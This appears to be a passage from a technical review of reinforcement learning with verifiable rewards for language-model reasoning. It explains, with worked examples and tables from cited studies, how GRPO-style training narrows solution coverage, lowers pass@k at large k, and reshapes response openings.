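A training step of size 1 adds these gradients to the logits. The probability of starting with *a* rises from 50 to 59.9 percent. The chance of a correct second step rises from 90 to 90.8 percent after *a*, and from 10 to 10.8 percent after *b*. Multiplying the probabilities along each path shows that the wrong path through *a* rises from 0.05 to 0.5987 × 0.0922 = 0.0552, while the correct path through *b* falls from 0.05 to 0.4013 × 0.1084 = 0.0435.

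The wrong path gains probability because it shares its first step, a, with the most successful path. At the start of the update, making a more likely raises the wrong path's log-probability at a rate of 0.200, while making its wrong ending less likely lowers it at a rate of only 0.081. The correct path through b loses probability because both effects have the same size but the opposite sign.

The table compares this gradient step, and further steps like it, with an exact tilt that reaches the same success rate as the first step, 58.7 percent. All entries are percentages.

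| Path | Start | Exact tilt | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, then correct | 45.0 | 52.8 | 54.3 | 69.8 | 88.6 | 98.8 |
| a, then wrong | 5.0 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| b, then correct | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| b, then wrong | 45.0 | 37.2 | 35.8 | 21.4 | 6.4 | 0.5 |

The tilt raises both correct paths by the same factor and lowers both wrong ones. It acts mostly on the second choice, adding 0.35 to the log-odds of a correct ending after either a or b, and adds 0.28 to the log-odds of choosing a at the first. The gradient step adds 0.40 at the first choice and only 0.09 at each second choice. A later choice gets a smaller gradient because the model reaches it only some of the time, and because the gradient shrinks when one option is already very likely.

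The wrong path becomes more likely only temporarily. Its probability peaks at about 5.8 percent, drops below its starting value at the sixth update and keeps falling. Once the model nearly always starts with *a*, further updates can barely raise the probability of *a*, but they still lower the probability of the wrong ending.

The correct path through b loses probability for much longer, at every one of the 100 steps. The model's success rate after starting with b rises from 10 to 22 percent over those steps, but by the end it starts with b less than 1 percent of the time.

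### From lost methods to lost questions

Correct responses can also lose probability when they share no steps with any other response. Suppose a question has two correct responses, with probabilities of 40 percent and 1 percent, and a huge number of wrong responses that together have the remaining 59 percent. The gradient on each correct response's logit is its probability times 0.59, which is 0.236 for the common one and 0.0059 for the rare one.

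After a step of size 1, the common response has a probability of 45.8 percent and the rare one has 0.91 percent. The update raised both logits, but it raised the common response's logit 40 times as much. Since the probabilities must sum to one, the rare response's probability fell.

In both examples, the model loses one way of solving a question but solves that question more often. Losing the ability to solve a question altogether requires another cause, and one possibility is that different questions share the same parameters. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) studies a simple model of this kind, in which the policy uses a single distribution over strategies for every question. The idealised update with a KL penalty exponentially tilts that shared distribution.

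Suppose strategy a solves 90 percent of questions and strategy b solves the other 10 percent. The base model picks each strategy half the time. An update that multiplies each strategy's probability by exp(10 × its average success rate) cuts b's probability to 0.03 percent. Pass@1 rises from 50 to 90 percent, but pass@256 falls from almost 100 to 91 percent. The base model has the higher pass rate from four attempts onwards.

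This is consistent with the proof that exact tilting preserves pass@k, because that proof assumes a separate tilt for the responses to each question. Here the same tilt applies to all the questions, so it favours whatever works on most of them.

### Coverage collapse

Training can also nearly eliminate the best response on its way to finding it. Huang and colleagues, who introduced response coverage as a measure of search time, prove this for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method behind GRPO. Their example has one prompt and three kinds of response:

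- The best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1/6.
- The runner-up has a reward of 1 − 3ε and a starting probability of 1/3.
- About 1/ε other responses have a reward of 0 and share the remaining half equally.

Here ε, which is at most 1/64, measures how close to the maximum reward training should get. Every response has its own logit, so no parameters are shared, and the gradients are exact. The learning rate α is fixed and no larger than 0.2.

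The theorem says that if expected reward eventually comes within ε of the maximum and stays there, the best response must first have become very rare. At some earlier step, its probability was between

(1/3) e^(−1/(4√ε)) and 7 e^(−1/(4√ε))

and the whole run takes at least e^(1/(4√ε)) / (630 α √ε) steps. The table gives these values for a learning rate of 0.2.

| ε | Lowest guaranteed fall of the best response | Furthest it falls by that step | Minimum number of steps |
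|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 in 390 | 1 in 8,100 | 680 |
| 0.0005 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 220,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 220 billion | 57 billion |

Sampling from the base model would produce the best response once in six attempts on average.

The collapse begins because the runner-up starts out twice as likely as the best response. Both rewards are far above the average of about 0.5, so training raises both logits, but it raises the runner-up's about twice as fast, and this lead compounds. Expected reward increases throughout because probability is moving away from responses that receive no reward.

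Once the runner-up dominates, the average reward is close to 1 − 3ε, so the best response is only about 3ε better than average. Its gradient is that small difference multiplied by its tiny probability, so training plateaus for a long time until the best response slowly regains probability.

The rewards in this example don't quite match RLVR, because no response to a single question could earn 0.997 under a strict 0/1 reward. The example fits better if each "response" is a strategy shared by many questions and its reward is the fraction of questions it solves. The best strategy then solves a few questions that the second-best cannot, and those questions become much harder to solve by sampling while average accuracy rises. Small rewards for format or brevity could also produce rewards this close together.

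### Why a KL penalty does not prevent the collapse

The theorem covers training with or without a KL penalty towards the base model. A strong penalty would keep the model too close to the base model to reach the required accuracy. Huang and colleagues show that the penalty weight λ can be at most 3ε / log 4, which is about 0.0022 when ε is 0.001.

A penalty this weak does little to stop the best response from disappearing. It grows with the logarithm of the fall in the response's probability, so a thousandfold fall adds only 0.0022 × log 1,000, or about 0.015, to the response's effective reward. The gradient then multiplies this by the response's current probability, which is now a thousand times smaller.

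The model loses coverage during training, even though the target of the penalised objective would have preserved it. At the largest permitted λ, this target, the exact tilt, makes the best response twice as likely as the runner-up, and at smaller values it favours the best response even more.

The penalty seems to help with recovery. Without it, the theorem's minimum number of steps grows with e^(1/(16ε)) instead, and exceeds 10²⁵ when ε = 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.2.

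### Resetting the reference

Huang and colleagues propose a strong penalty towards a reference that keeps moving. In their approximate policy mirror descent (APMD), training repeats two operations:

1. Copy the current model and use the copy as the reference.
2. Train the model towards the exponential tilt of that reference, with a strong KL penalty.

The strong penalty keeps each target close to the current model, so the model can get near that target before any good response becomes too rare. Resetting the reference then lets these small improvements add up.

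The guarantee requires the model to approximate each target very closely. With T resets and a base response coverage of C, the reverse KL divergence from each target can be at most

1 / (64 C T² log(eT))

For T = 100 and C = 6, that is about 0.00000005. If every round meets this condition, then for at least 79 percent of prompts the model stays at least half as likely as the base model to produce a best response.

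In a numerical example with 102 responses, the best response has a reward of 1, the runner-up 0.8 and the other 100 responses 0. REINFORCE, with a fixed reference and a penalty weight of 0.042, took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99. APMD, with a penalty about 30 times as strong and the reference reset every 100 steps, took 2,911. Resetting the reference every 10 steps reduced this to 520.

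Huang and colleagues also prove that simplified versions of PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and GRPO preserve coverage if they combine resets with a strong penalty. All of the proofs treat a response as one unit instead of a sequence of tokens. Those that also count gradient steps assume fixed features and a single layer of trainable weights.

In practice, many recipes also depart from this theory by taking only one to four gradient steps per batch of responses and using a weak penalty or none. The DeepSeek run, for example, reset its reference but used a very weak penalty. Whether clipping alone can preserve coverage is an open question.

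### When training commits to the wrong answer

The collapse in Huang and colleagues' theorem happens with exact gradients. Zhou's explanation of pass@k inversion, where the base model overtakes the trained one at large k, depends on finite sampling. Zhou treats the base model's responses to each question as a mixture of two families, one always correct, with total probability s, and the other always wrong. In this account, the trained model gives only correct responses to a question if s was at or above some threshold, and only wrong ones otherwise.

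The change in the chance of solving a question within k attempts is then

- (1 − s)^k, a gain, if s is at or above the threshold
- −[1 − (1 − s)^k], a loss, if s is below it

Suppose the threshold is 0.1. Half the questions in a benchmark have s = 0.3, and the other half have s = 0.02. Training raises pass@1 from 16 to 50 percent, because the model now always solves the easier half. But from seven attempts per question onward, the base model solves more questions than the trained model. With 256 attempts, the base model solves nearly every question, while the trained model still solves only half.

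Zhou assumes that this commitment happens and does not derive it from GRPO. The argument for it is that when correct answers are rare, most groups contain none. If each rollout has a probability s = 0.02 of being correct, all eight rollouts fail in 85 percent of groups. Such a group does not reward the wrong answer, but it also does nothing to preserve the correct one when updates on other questions change the shared parameters.

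Zhou tested this account by changing the training on questions that looked at risk. The method, Per-Problem Base Anchoring (PBA), samples eight responses to each training question from the frozen base model. Questions with at least one correct response get the usual GRPO update, and the rest get a KL penalty towards the base model instead. PBA protected about 70 percent of the questions.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on the Omni-MATH test set. The last column shows the change in pass@256 on the boundary questions in a separate set of 3,000 questions. Boundary questions are those the base model can solve but rarely does.

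| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Change on boundary questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | – |
| GRPO, mean of three runs | 25.1 | 68.3 | −39 |
| GRPO with PBA, mean of three runs | 29.0 | 73.0 | +2 |
| GRPO with 70 percent of questions protected at random, one run | 22.4 | 69.7 | −24 |
| GRPO without the at-risk questions, one run | 26.7 | 70.5 | −12 |

PBA beat GRPO on both measures in all three pairs of runs, and protecting random questions helped much less. These results support the idea that the damage occurs mainly on questions the model rarely answers correctly.

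In the last row, leaving out at-risk questions removed more than two thirds of the boundary loss, which is harder to reconcile with the proposed cause. If these questions mostly produced groups with no successes, they would contribute almost no gradient, and leaving them out should change little. Some of the boundary loss may therefore come from updates on these questions when their groups do contain a success, although a single run is weak evidence.

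The boundary figures also warrant caution because the published counts conflict. Zhou reports an average of 654 lost boundary questions per GRPO run but only 201 lost questions of all kinds.

### Rare solutions that the group misses

A group can contain successes and still leave out a rare correct method. *F-GRPO* calculates how often this happens. Let μ be the probability of any correct response, τ the probability of a correct response that uses the rare method, and N the group size. The chance that a group produces an update but contains no example of the rare method is

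(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The first term is the chance that all N rollouts miss the rare method. The other two terms remove groups whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong, since those groups produce no update.

In the two-step tree, μ is 0.5 and the correct path through b has τ = 0.05. The chance of an update that misses it is

| Group size (N) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
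| Chance | 45% | 71% | 66% | 44% | 19% | 4% |

Very small groups often produce no update, and large groups usually include the rare path. The risk is highest in between.

*F-GRPO* then analyses what such an update does to the missing responses. In a simplified model where each response has its own logit, the change in the logit of response i is

(η/N) × p_i × (R_i − S)

where η is the learning rate, p_i is the response's probability, and S adds up probability times reward over the distinct responses in the group. A response outside the group counts as having R_i = 0, whether or not it is correct. With 0/1 rewards, S is positive as soon as the group contains a success, so the logit of every missing response falls. The sampled successes also take probability from all the others through the softmax. The total probability of correct responses can therefore rise while the missing ones lose probability.

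A simulation with 128,000 possible responses, 10,000 of them correct, showed the same pattern. The total probability of correct responses rose at every group size. But at intermediate sizes, most of the probability initially assigned to correct responses was on ones that ended up less likely than they started. That share was almost zero with 131,072 samples per group.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B with several group sizes. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The last column shows how much training raised the negative log-likelihood of a fixed set of correct solutions that were rare under the base model. Higher values mean those solutions became less likely.

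| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Increase for rare solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.9 | 70.5 | – |
| GRPO, N = 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| GRPO, N = 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 0.44 |
| GRPO, N = 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| GRPO, N = 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 0.66 |
| GRPO, N = 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |
| F-GRPO, N = 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 | 0.46 |

Pass@256 was lowest at a group size of eight, where rare solutions also lost the most. At a group size of two, GRPO more than tripled the base model's pass@1 and still raised its pass@256 by 4.5 points, so accuracy can improve without shrinkage. The formula cannot predict which group size will give the lowest pass@256, because μ and τ differ between questions and change during training.

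The F-GRPO method multiplies each question's advantages by

(1 − X/N)^γ

where X is the number of successes in the group. With γ = 0.5, a group with one success in eight keeps 94 percent of its usual weight, and a group with seven successes keeps 35 percent. The model therefore spends less of its training on making common solutions even more common.

Across three models and three training algorithms, this weighting raised average mathematics pass@256 in all nine combinations, by 3.9 points on average, and never lowered average pass@1. But much of the improvement may come from smaller updates. For Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight, lowering GRPO's learning rate to match the average reduction in update size raised pass@256 from 64.1 to 69.2, and F-GRPO added only another 1.1 points.

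On benchmarks outside mathematics, the weighting itself seemed to matter more. The lower learning rate raised pass@256 from 55.9 to 57.9, while F-GRPO reached 63.3.

Pass@k can also fall when there is no alternative correct method to lose. In a maze experiment, the checker accepted only one sequence of moves per maze, yet GRPO still lowered pass@k early in training. That drop must come from mazes that the model became less able to solve, which again suggests interference between questions. After training, GRPO's pass@256 was between 67.3 and 76.9 percent, depending on group size, compared with 75.9 to 96.5 percent for F-GRPO with γ = 0.5.

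### Diversity loss at perfect accuracy

A model can keep losing correct solutions even after it stops making mistakes. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a path-finding task, where the model receives a start and a target in a network of nodes and must write a valid route between them. The theory assumes that the model's choice of next node depends only on the current node and the target.

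A valid route gets a reward of 1 and an invalid one gets 0. Training does not subtract the average reward, so every valid route that the model samples becomes more likely. This is equivalent to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own valid routes. Without a KL penalty, the probability of invalid routes on the training questions falls towards zero.

Wang and colleagues then consider a model that has already reached this point. They measure its diversity by the forward KL divergence from an even split over all valid next nodes to the model's probabilities. The expected divergence never falls from one update to the next, so on average the model moves further from the even split.

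Random sampling can strengthen one valid path and weaken another even though the expected change in the model's logits is zero. Suppose two next nodes are valid and equally likely. With a step of size 1, sampling either one moves the split to 73 and 27 percent in its favour. The model then has a 73 percent chance of sampling the favoured node again, which moves the split to 82 and 18, and a 27 percent chance of sampling the other node, which moves it to 39 and 61.

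This second update doesn't change the average difference between the logits, but the average divergence from an even split rises from 0.12 to 0.20. Sampling keeps adding random changes, and nothing pulls the model back towards the even split.

This last result does not directly apply to GRPO, where the drift can continue only on questions that still produce both successes and failures.

The experiments used a one-layer transformer and a random network of 100 nodes. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100 percent training accuracy, and the number of different correct routes it produced for each pair of nodes in 100 attempts kept falling until only one remained. As this diversity disappeared, further training also lowered accuracy on new pairs.

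A KL penalty changes where training can settle. For a given current node and target, each next node with nonzero probability then has a probability proportional to

(base probability) × exp(chance of a valid route through that node / λ)

The penalty therefore stops the probability of a rare but valid choice from drifting towards zero, and also limits how high that probability can rise. In the experiments, stronger penalties left the model with more distinct routes but lower training accuracy.

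## Which responses and tokens does training strengthen?

GRPO strengthens an opening step when that step is more common in the successful rollouts for a question than in the failed ones, because all tokens in a rollout share the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that tokens share an advantage in this way for any task where the only reward comes at the end of a response.

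In a group of 16 rollouts with four successes, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all four successes and three of the 12 failures begin with the same step, the total credit for that step is 4 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about +5.2, while the wrong continuation in each of the three failures gets only −0.58. The update therefore makes the first step of those failed attempts more likely. Whether the full attempts also become more likely depends on how much less likely their wrong continuations become, as in the two-step tree.

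With equal credit, a mistake that makes success less likely still loses probability on average. Mishra and colleagues note that a single rollout's reward is an unbiased but noisy estimate of how good each step was. If a model solves a question 25 percent of the time, but only 10 percent of the time after a certain mistake, some rollouts with the mistake will succeed and reinforce it. Over many rollouts, the failures outweigh these successes and the mistake becomes less likely. Averaging does not remove a mistake that leaves the final answer right, because the checker rewards those rollouts every time.

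Training can also weaken correct steps when they appear in failed responses. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) examined Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as it learned to answer questions with a search tool. The first action is usually a search query, and the study counted a failed response's query as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a successful response's query. By step 140, about 60 percent of failed responses began with a correct search. Likelihoods fell as this overlap grew, and they fell faster after step 120. The overlap alone would not produce this decline, because an opening that is equally common in successes and failures receives zero total credit. The paper also attributes the decline to failed responses with very low likelihood, which have a disproportionate effect on the update.

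### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, measured how often training rewards faulty reasoning. They sampled responses to competition problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, and used Qwen3-32B to judge the reasoning. Between 20 and 40 percent of the responses with the right final answer were flawed positives, meaning they contained at least one logically invalid step, such as a guess or an unjustified jump.

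Two further measurements by Ding and colleagues seem to disagree about whether the share of flawed positives falls during training. They first simulated training by sorting questions according to how often a model solved them. Flawed positives were most common on questions with low success rates and much rarer on questions with high ones. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose steadily, but about 30 percent of its correct responses were flawed throughout training.

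The simulation compares easy and hard questions at a single moment, so it does not show that training removes flawed reasoning. The real run is better evidence. Its result is close to that of an exact tilt, which would not change the share of correct responses to each question that contain flawed reasoning. If that share stays at 30 percent while accuracy rises from 20 to 60 percent, correct responses with flawed reasoning grow from 6 to 18 percent of all responses.

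Ding and colleagues argue that rewarding flawed positives helps early in training but hurts later. Early on, a model may have few fully sound solutions to learn from, and it still learns something from partly faulty ones. Later, the same reward preserves the faulty habits. To test this, they gave flawed positives the same negative reward as wrong answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 improved more slowly at first but ended clearly higher than with ordinary rewards.

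During training, the FAPO method switches from reinforcing flawed positives to suppressing them when sound successes begin to outnumber failures. A sound success receives a reward of 1, a flawed positive 0 and a failure −1. In a group with two sound successes, two flawed positives and four failures, the average reward is −0.25, so the flawed positives are above average and the update reinforces them. With four sound successes, two flawed positives and two failures, the average is +0.25, so the update suppresses them.

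FAPO reduced the share of responses with flawed reasoning and raised accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. This supports the view that rewarding flawed reasoning hinders learning. The main evidence that flawed reasoning can help the model learn is the early slowdown, which comes from one preliminary trial.

The exact shares depend on the judge. Ding and colleagues found that many models flag trivial faults such as unsimplified fractions, while Taşaltı and colleagues' audit found judges that missed altered numbers, so the true share could be higher or lower than 30 percent. The results support the claim that training strengthens some faulty paths that reach the right answer. They do not show that paths to wrong answers gain probability, or that the model can no longer solve some questions as a result.

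### Learning only from successes or only from failures

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested the two halves of the reward signal separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with eight rollouts per problem. One run trained only on correct responses, making them more likely, and another trained only on wrong responses, making them less likely. The table shows pass@1 and pass@256 in percent.

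| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC 2023, 1 | AMC 2023, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Both, successes weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

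Training on correct responses alone narrowed the model most. On MATH, the trained model solved fewer problems than the base model when each had four or more attempts. Training on wrong responses alone improved accuracy nearly as much and lost no coverage at 256 attempts. Its lead over the base model on AIME 2025 was two of 30 questions, so the result is better evidence that this training preserves coverage than that it expands it.

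Zhu and colleagues explain the difference through the next-token scores. Suppose the model samples token y, and π_v is the probability of token v. Reinforcing a correct response changes the scores in proportion to

- π_y (1 − π_y) for the sampled token
- −π_v π_y for every other token v

Penalising a wrong response reverses both signs. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and the model samples the first. After a step of size 1, reinforcement lowers both alternatives, changing the probabilities to about 69, 23 and 8 percent. A penalty raises both alternatives, changing the probabilities to about 50, 38 and 11 percent. Most of the probability that the first token loses goes to the second, which was already the more likely alternative.

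The factor 1 − π_y also limits the damage to sound steps in failed responses. If the model already assigns a token 99 percent probability, a penalty barely changes that probability. This may be why penalising whole failed responses, including their sound openings, did not reduce pass@256 here.

However, the gradients do not fully explain the gap. The probabilities of success and failure sum to one, so raising the first is the same objective as lowering the second, and with exact gradients the two runs would make identical updates. The difference must come from practical features of training, such as finite samples and several updates per batch.

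Correct-only and wrong-only training differ once the model has solved a question. Correct-only training keeps reinforcing whichever solution the model samples, and the random drift that Wang and colleagues described in path-finding can then remove the other solutions. Wrong-only training stops on that question because there are no failures left to penalise. Entropy on test questions fell quickly in the correct-only run and stayed near the base model's level in the wrong-only run.

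The last row of the table shows Weighted-REINFORCE, the method that came out of this experiment. It trains on both correct and incorrect responses but multiplies the reward for correct ones by 0.1. Its pass@k was the best or tied for best on MATH up to 64 attempts, and on AIME 2025 at every budget above one attempt.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a second model, Qwen3-4B, with its strong reasoning mode switched off. Training only on wrong responses raised its MATH accuracy to 94.0 percent, close to the 94.5 percent it reaches with the mode on, while training only on correct responses brought no improvement. They recommend their weighted method for models that start with strong abilities, such as the Qwen family, and the result may not carry over to weaker models.

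These experiments support the claim that reinforcing sampled successes makes other correct solutions less likely. *Rewarding the Unlikely* reports results consistent with this claim. GRPO substantially raised the success rate for up to 16 attempts, but the benefit shrank as the number of attempts grew towards 512. Neither study tracked incorrect solutions that share steps with correct ones.

### Fewer distinct paths, both right and wrong

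Reinforcement learning sharply reduces the number of different wrong solutions. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) drew 256 responses per question and grouped the correct and wrong ones separately by text similarity. The table gives the average number of groups per question for 1.5-billion-parameter models. The supervised model learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1.

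| Model | AIME 2024, correct | AIME 2024, wrong | AIME 2025, correct | AIME 2025, wrong | AMC 2023, correct | AMC 2023, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.4 | 88.2 | 4.4 | 97.1 | 15.1 | 52.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 46.1 | 2.3 | 41.1 | 8.0 | 21.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.2 | 82.2 | 14.4 | 67.2 | 26.4 | 36.1 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 22.5 | 22.6 | 7.0 | 16.5 | 16.8 | 7.6 |

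Reinforcement learning cut the number of wrong groups by about half or more in every comparison. It usually cut the correct groups too, although on AIME 2024 the supervised model kept all of its variety. Supervised fine-tuning increased the number of correct groups and left many wrong ones in place. A test on programming problems with 7-billion-parameter models gave similar results.

The number of wrong groups fell partly because a more accurate model writes fewer wrong responses to sort. The number of correct groups also fell, even though the model wrote more correct responses.

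This is the clearest evidence against a simple version of the shared-path account, in which training strengthens wrong paths in general. A narrower version, in which a few wrong paths gain probability while dozens of others disappear, is still possible because a count of groups does not measure how often the model uses each one.

Matsutani and colleagues also looked at individual steps by sorting the sentences from all the responses into 2,000 clusters by meaning. They treated each cluster as a point in a graph, with a link wherever one sentence followed another. How often a model visits a point falls roughly exponentially with the point's rank r, as e^(−βr). Reinforcement learning made the decay rate β about 2.5 times as large, and supervised fine-tuning reduced it to about a third.

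If β were 0.05 for the base model, its ten most visited points would receive 39 percent of all visits. They would receive 71 percent if β were 2.5 times as large, and 15 percent if it were a third as large. Reinforcement learning therefore concentrates reasoning on a few common steps, as one would expect if it strengthens steps that many correct responses share. The graphs combine correct and incorrect responses, so they do not show how many incorrect responses also pass through those steps.

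### Small changes at a few tokens

Reinforcement learning barely changes next-token probabilities at most positions. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) compared the probabilities from Qwen2.5-32B before and after training, at every position in responses written by the trained versions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was close to zero at more than 83 percent of positions for the version trained with DAPO and at more than 98 percent for the SimpleRL-Zoo version. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

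Where the two models differed substantially, the trained model mostly promoted tokens that the base model already ranked high. At these positions, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80 percent of the time for DAPO and more than 90 percent for SimpleRL. Only about 5 percent of DAPO's first choices there had a probability below 1 percent under the base model.

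To test whether these few changes matter, Meng and colleagues had one model write each response and the other choose the token wherever the two models' predictions differed enough. The table shows the results on AIME 2024. Token counts are averages per response and exclude swaps in which both models chose the same token.

| Model writing most of the response | Source of the swapped tokens | Tokens changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
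|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Swapping a small share of the tokens is enough to transfer the whole gain in accuracy or erase it. Accuracy changed gradually with more swaps, so the gain came from many decisions spread through the response.

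Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, ran a similar test with four pairs of base and trained models on MATH500, always taking the most probable token. The trained model's most probable token differed from the base model's at 1 to 4 percent of positions, and it fell outside the base model's top five at no more than 0.12 percent of positions. Using the trained model's token at every disagreement reproduced its accuracy exactly. This result was guaranteed, because without randomness the procedure generates the trained model's own response.

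In a control test, random alternatives from the base model's top 20 tokens did not improve accuracy, so the choice of token matters as well as its position. Another test used the trained model's token only where the base model's entropy was high. This changed 1.2 to 8.3 percent of tokens and recovered all of the gain for one model pair and much of it for the others. Training therefore mostly changes decisions where the base model was already uncertain.

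Such small changes can still greatly reduce coverage, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If training lowers the probability of one early token from 20 to 0.2 percent, every solution that begins with it becomes a hundred times less likely, even if the probabilities at later positions stay the same. However, the swap experiments measured accuracy and did not test whether the same tokens explain why the model no longer solves some questions.

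### How responses begin

The largest changes tend to come at the start of a response. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on either mathematics or instruction following, where a program checks requirements such as length and format, and compared predictions along responses written by the base models. On AIME questions, the predictions diverged 9.8 to 106.7 times as much at the first token as in the interior of the response.

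As in the other token studies, training mostly reordered the base model's leading candidates. An exception was the first token of an AIME response, where instruction-following training could make a rare token the most likely one. The trained models' most likely first token had a median rank of 14.5 in one base model and 18 in the other, and its average probabilities in those base models were 1.9 and 0.4 percent.

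During instruction-following training, the models' responses to mathematics questions began to open with immediate answers instead of step-by-step derivations, and the share of AIME questions solved fell at every attempt limit from 4 to 32. Wei and colleagues then controlled the opening directly and found that it affected how well the model searched for solutions. This suggests that the share fell because the models started their responses differently, rather than because they lost mathematical ability in general.

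The shift also left fewer questions that could give GRPO a signal in later training, since GRPO needs both successes and failures among the responses to a question. When mathematics training followed instruction-following training, the share of questions with both among 32 responses fell from 33.6 to 1.6 percent within 20 steps. By then, half of the questions had no successes. Each training setup was run only once, so the exact figures could vary.

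*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* gives a more precise picture of lost openings. Its task, Countdown, asks the model to combine given numbers into a target number, and a solver can list every valid solution. The study groups solutions by their first number and operation, and splits the chance of solving a problem through group b into two factors:

P(solve through b) = P(start with b) × P(finish correctly after starting with b)

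The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and measured the log-probability of a fixed set of valid solutions early and late in the run. On average, it fell by 4.50 per token up to the first operation and by only 0.28 per token after it. A GRPO run showed the same imbalance. Some of the drop up to the first operation may reflect wording, because the solver supplied the text of the solutions, but a second test does not have this problem.

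In that test, the researchers wrote the first number and operation for the model and let it continue. Late in the PPO run, this raised the rate of valid solutions in the chosen group from 1.8 to 21.2 percent. The model could still finish solutions that it no longer started on its own. For 28 groups that it had used at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275, it finished correctly 53 percent of the time at step 275 when given the opening, compared with 48 percent at step 50.

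Training also narrows the approaches models use on ordinary mathematics problems. On one GSM8K question about baking cookies, the 7-billion-parameter base model worked backwards from the final number in 10 of its 59 correct responses. The version trained with SimpleRL never did so in 64 attempts, and 53 of its responses set up the same forward equation. When given first calculations that they had stopped using, trained models still reached valid solutions 85 percent of the time on GSM8K and 71 percent on MATH500.

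These results strongly support one part of the account, that correct solutions lose probability when they begin differently from the most successful ones. They also show that training improved the later steps of solutions, which the account leaves out. Given the same Countdown openings, the model's rate of valid solutions rose by 10.7 percentage points between training steps 50 and 275. The study attributes about two thirds of the total gain in solving probability to better execution and one third to different openings. Better execution makes wrong endings less likely after a given opening, so it counteracts any probability that wrong paths gain from sharing that opening.

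### Do wrong paths gain probability?

In one experiment, training strengthened incorrect responses more than correct ones. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on tasks that require two operations in sequence, where fewer than 2 percent of rollouts succeeded. The average log-probability per token rose from −0.127 to −0.107 for correct programs and from −0.352 to −0.286 for incorrect ones, a gain about three times as large. Pass@64 rose only from 21.2 to 21.4 percent.

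For a program of 100 tokens, those gains would make a typical correct program about 7 times as likely and a typical incorrect one more than 700 times as likely. But the incorrect programs started with lower log-probabilities, which could therefore rise further before reaching the maximum of zero. Log-probabilities rose by 16 percent of their initial distance from zero for correct programs and by 19 percent for incorrect ones. The paper attributes this to rewards so rare that GRPO could not distinguish the correct programs and instead sharpened the whole distribution almost evenly. The experiment shows that wrong responses can gain probability under GRPO, but not that shared steps were the reason.

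*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* includes an example of a wrong response that contains sound reasoning. The correct answer to one OlympiadBench problem is 179/250, but the trained ProRL model gave 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts. The published response identifies the overlap that 89/125 leaves out, but then expresses doubt and gives 89/125 anyway. The example comes from the model after training, so it cannot show how the wrong answer became so common.

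A direct test would pair correct and wrong base-model responses that share an opening and track the probability of each throughout training. For comparison, it would also track wrong responses with unrelated openings. We found no published experiment that does this. Countdown would suit such a test because a solver can find every valid way to finish from a given opening, but *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* measures likelihood only for valid solutions.

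## When does training solve questions the base model could not?

Most studies that count questions lost after training also count some gained. For a gained question, the base model may have only needed more attempts, may have had the right skills but almost never combined them correctly, or may have lacked a skill altogether. Sampling can show only that the base model did not succeed within a given number of attempts, so every claim of expansion depends on that number.

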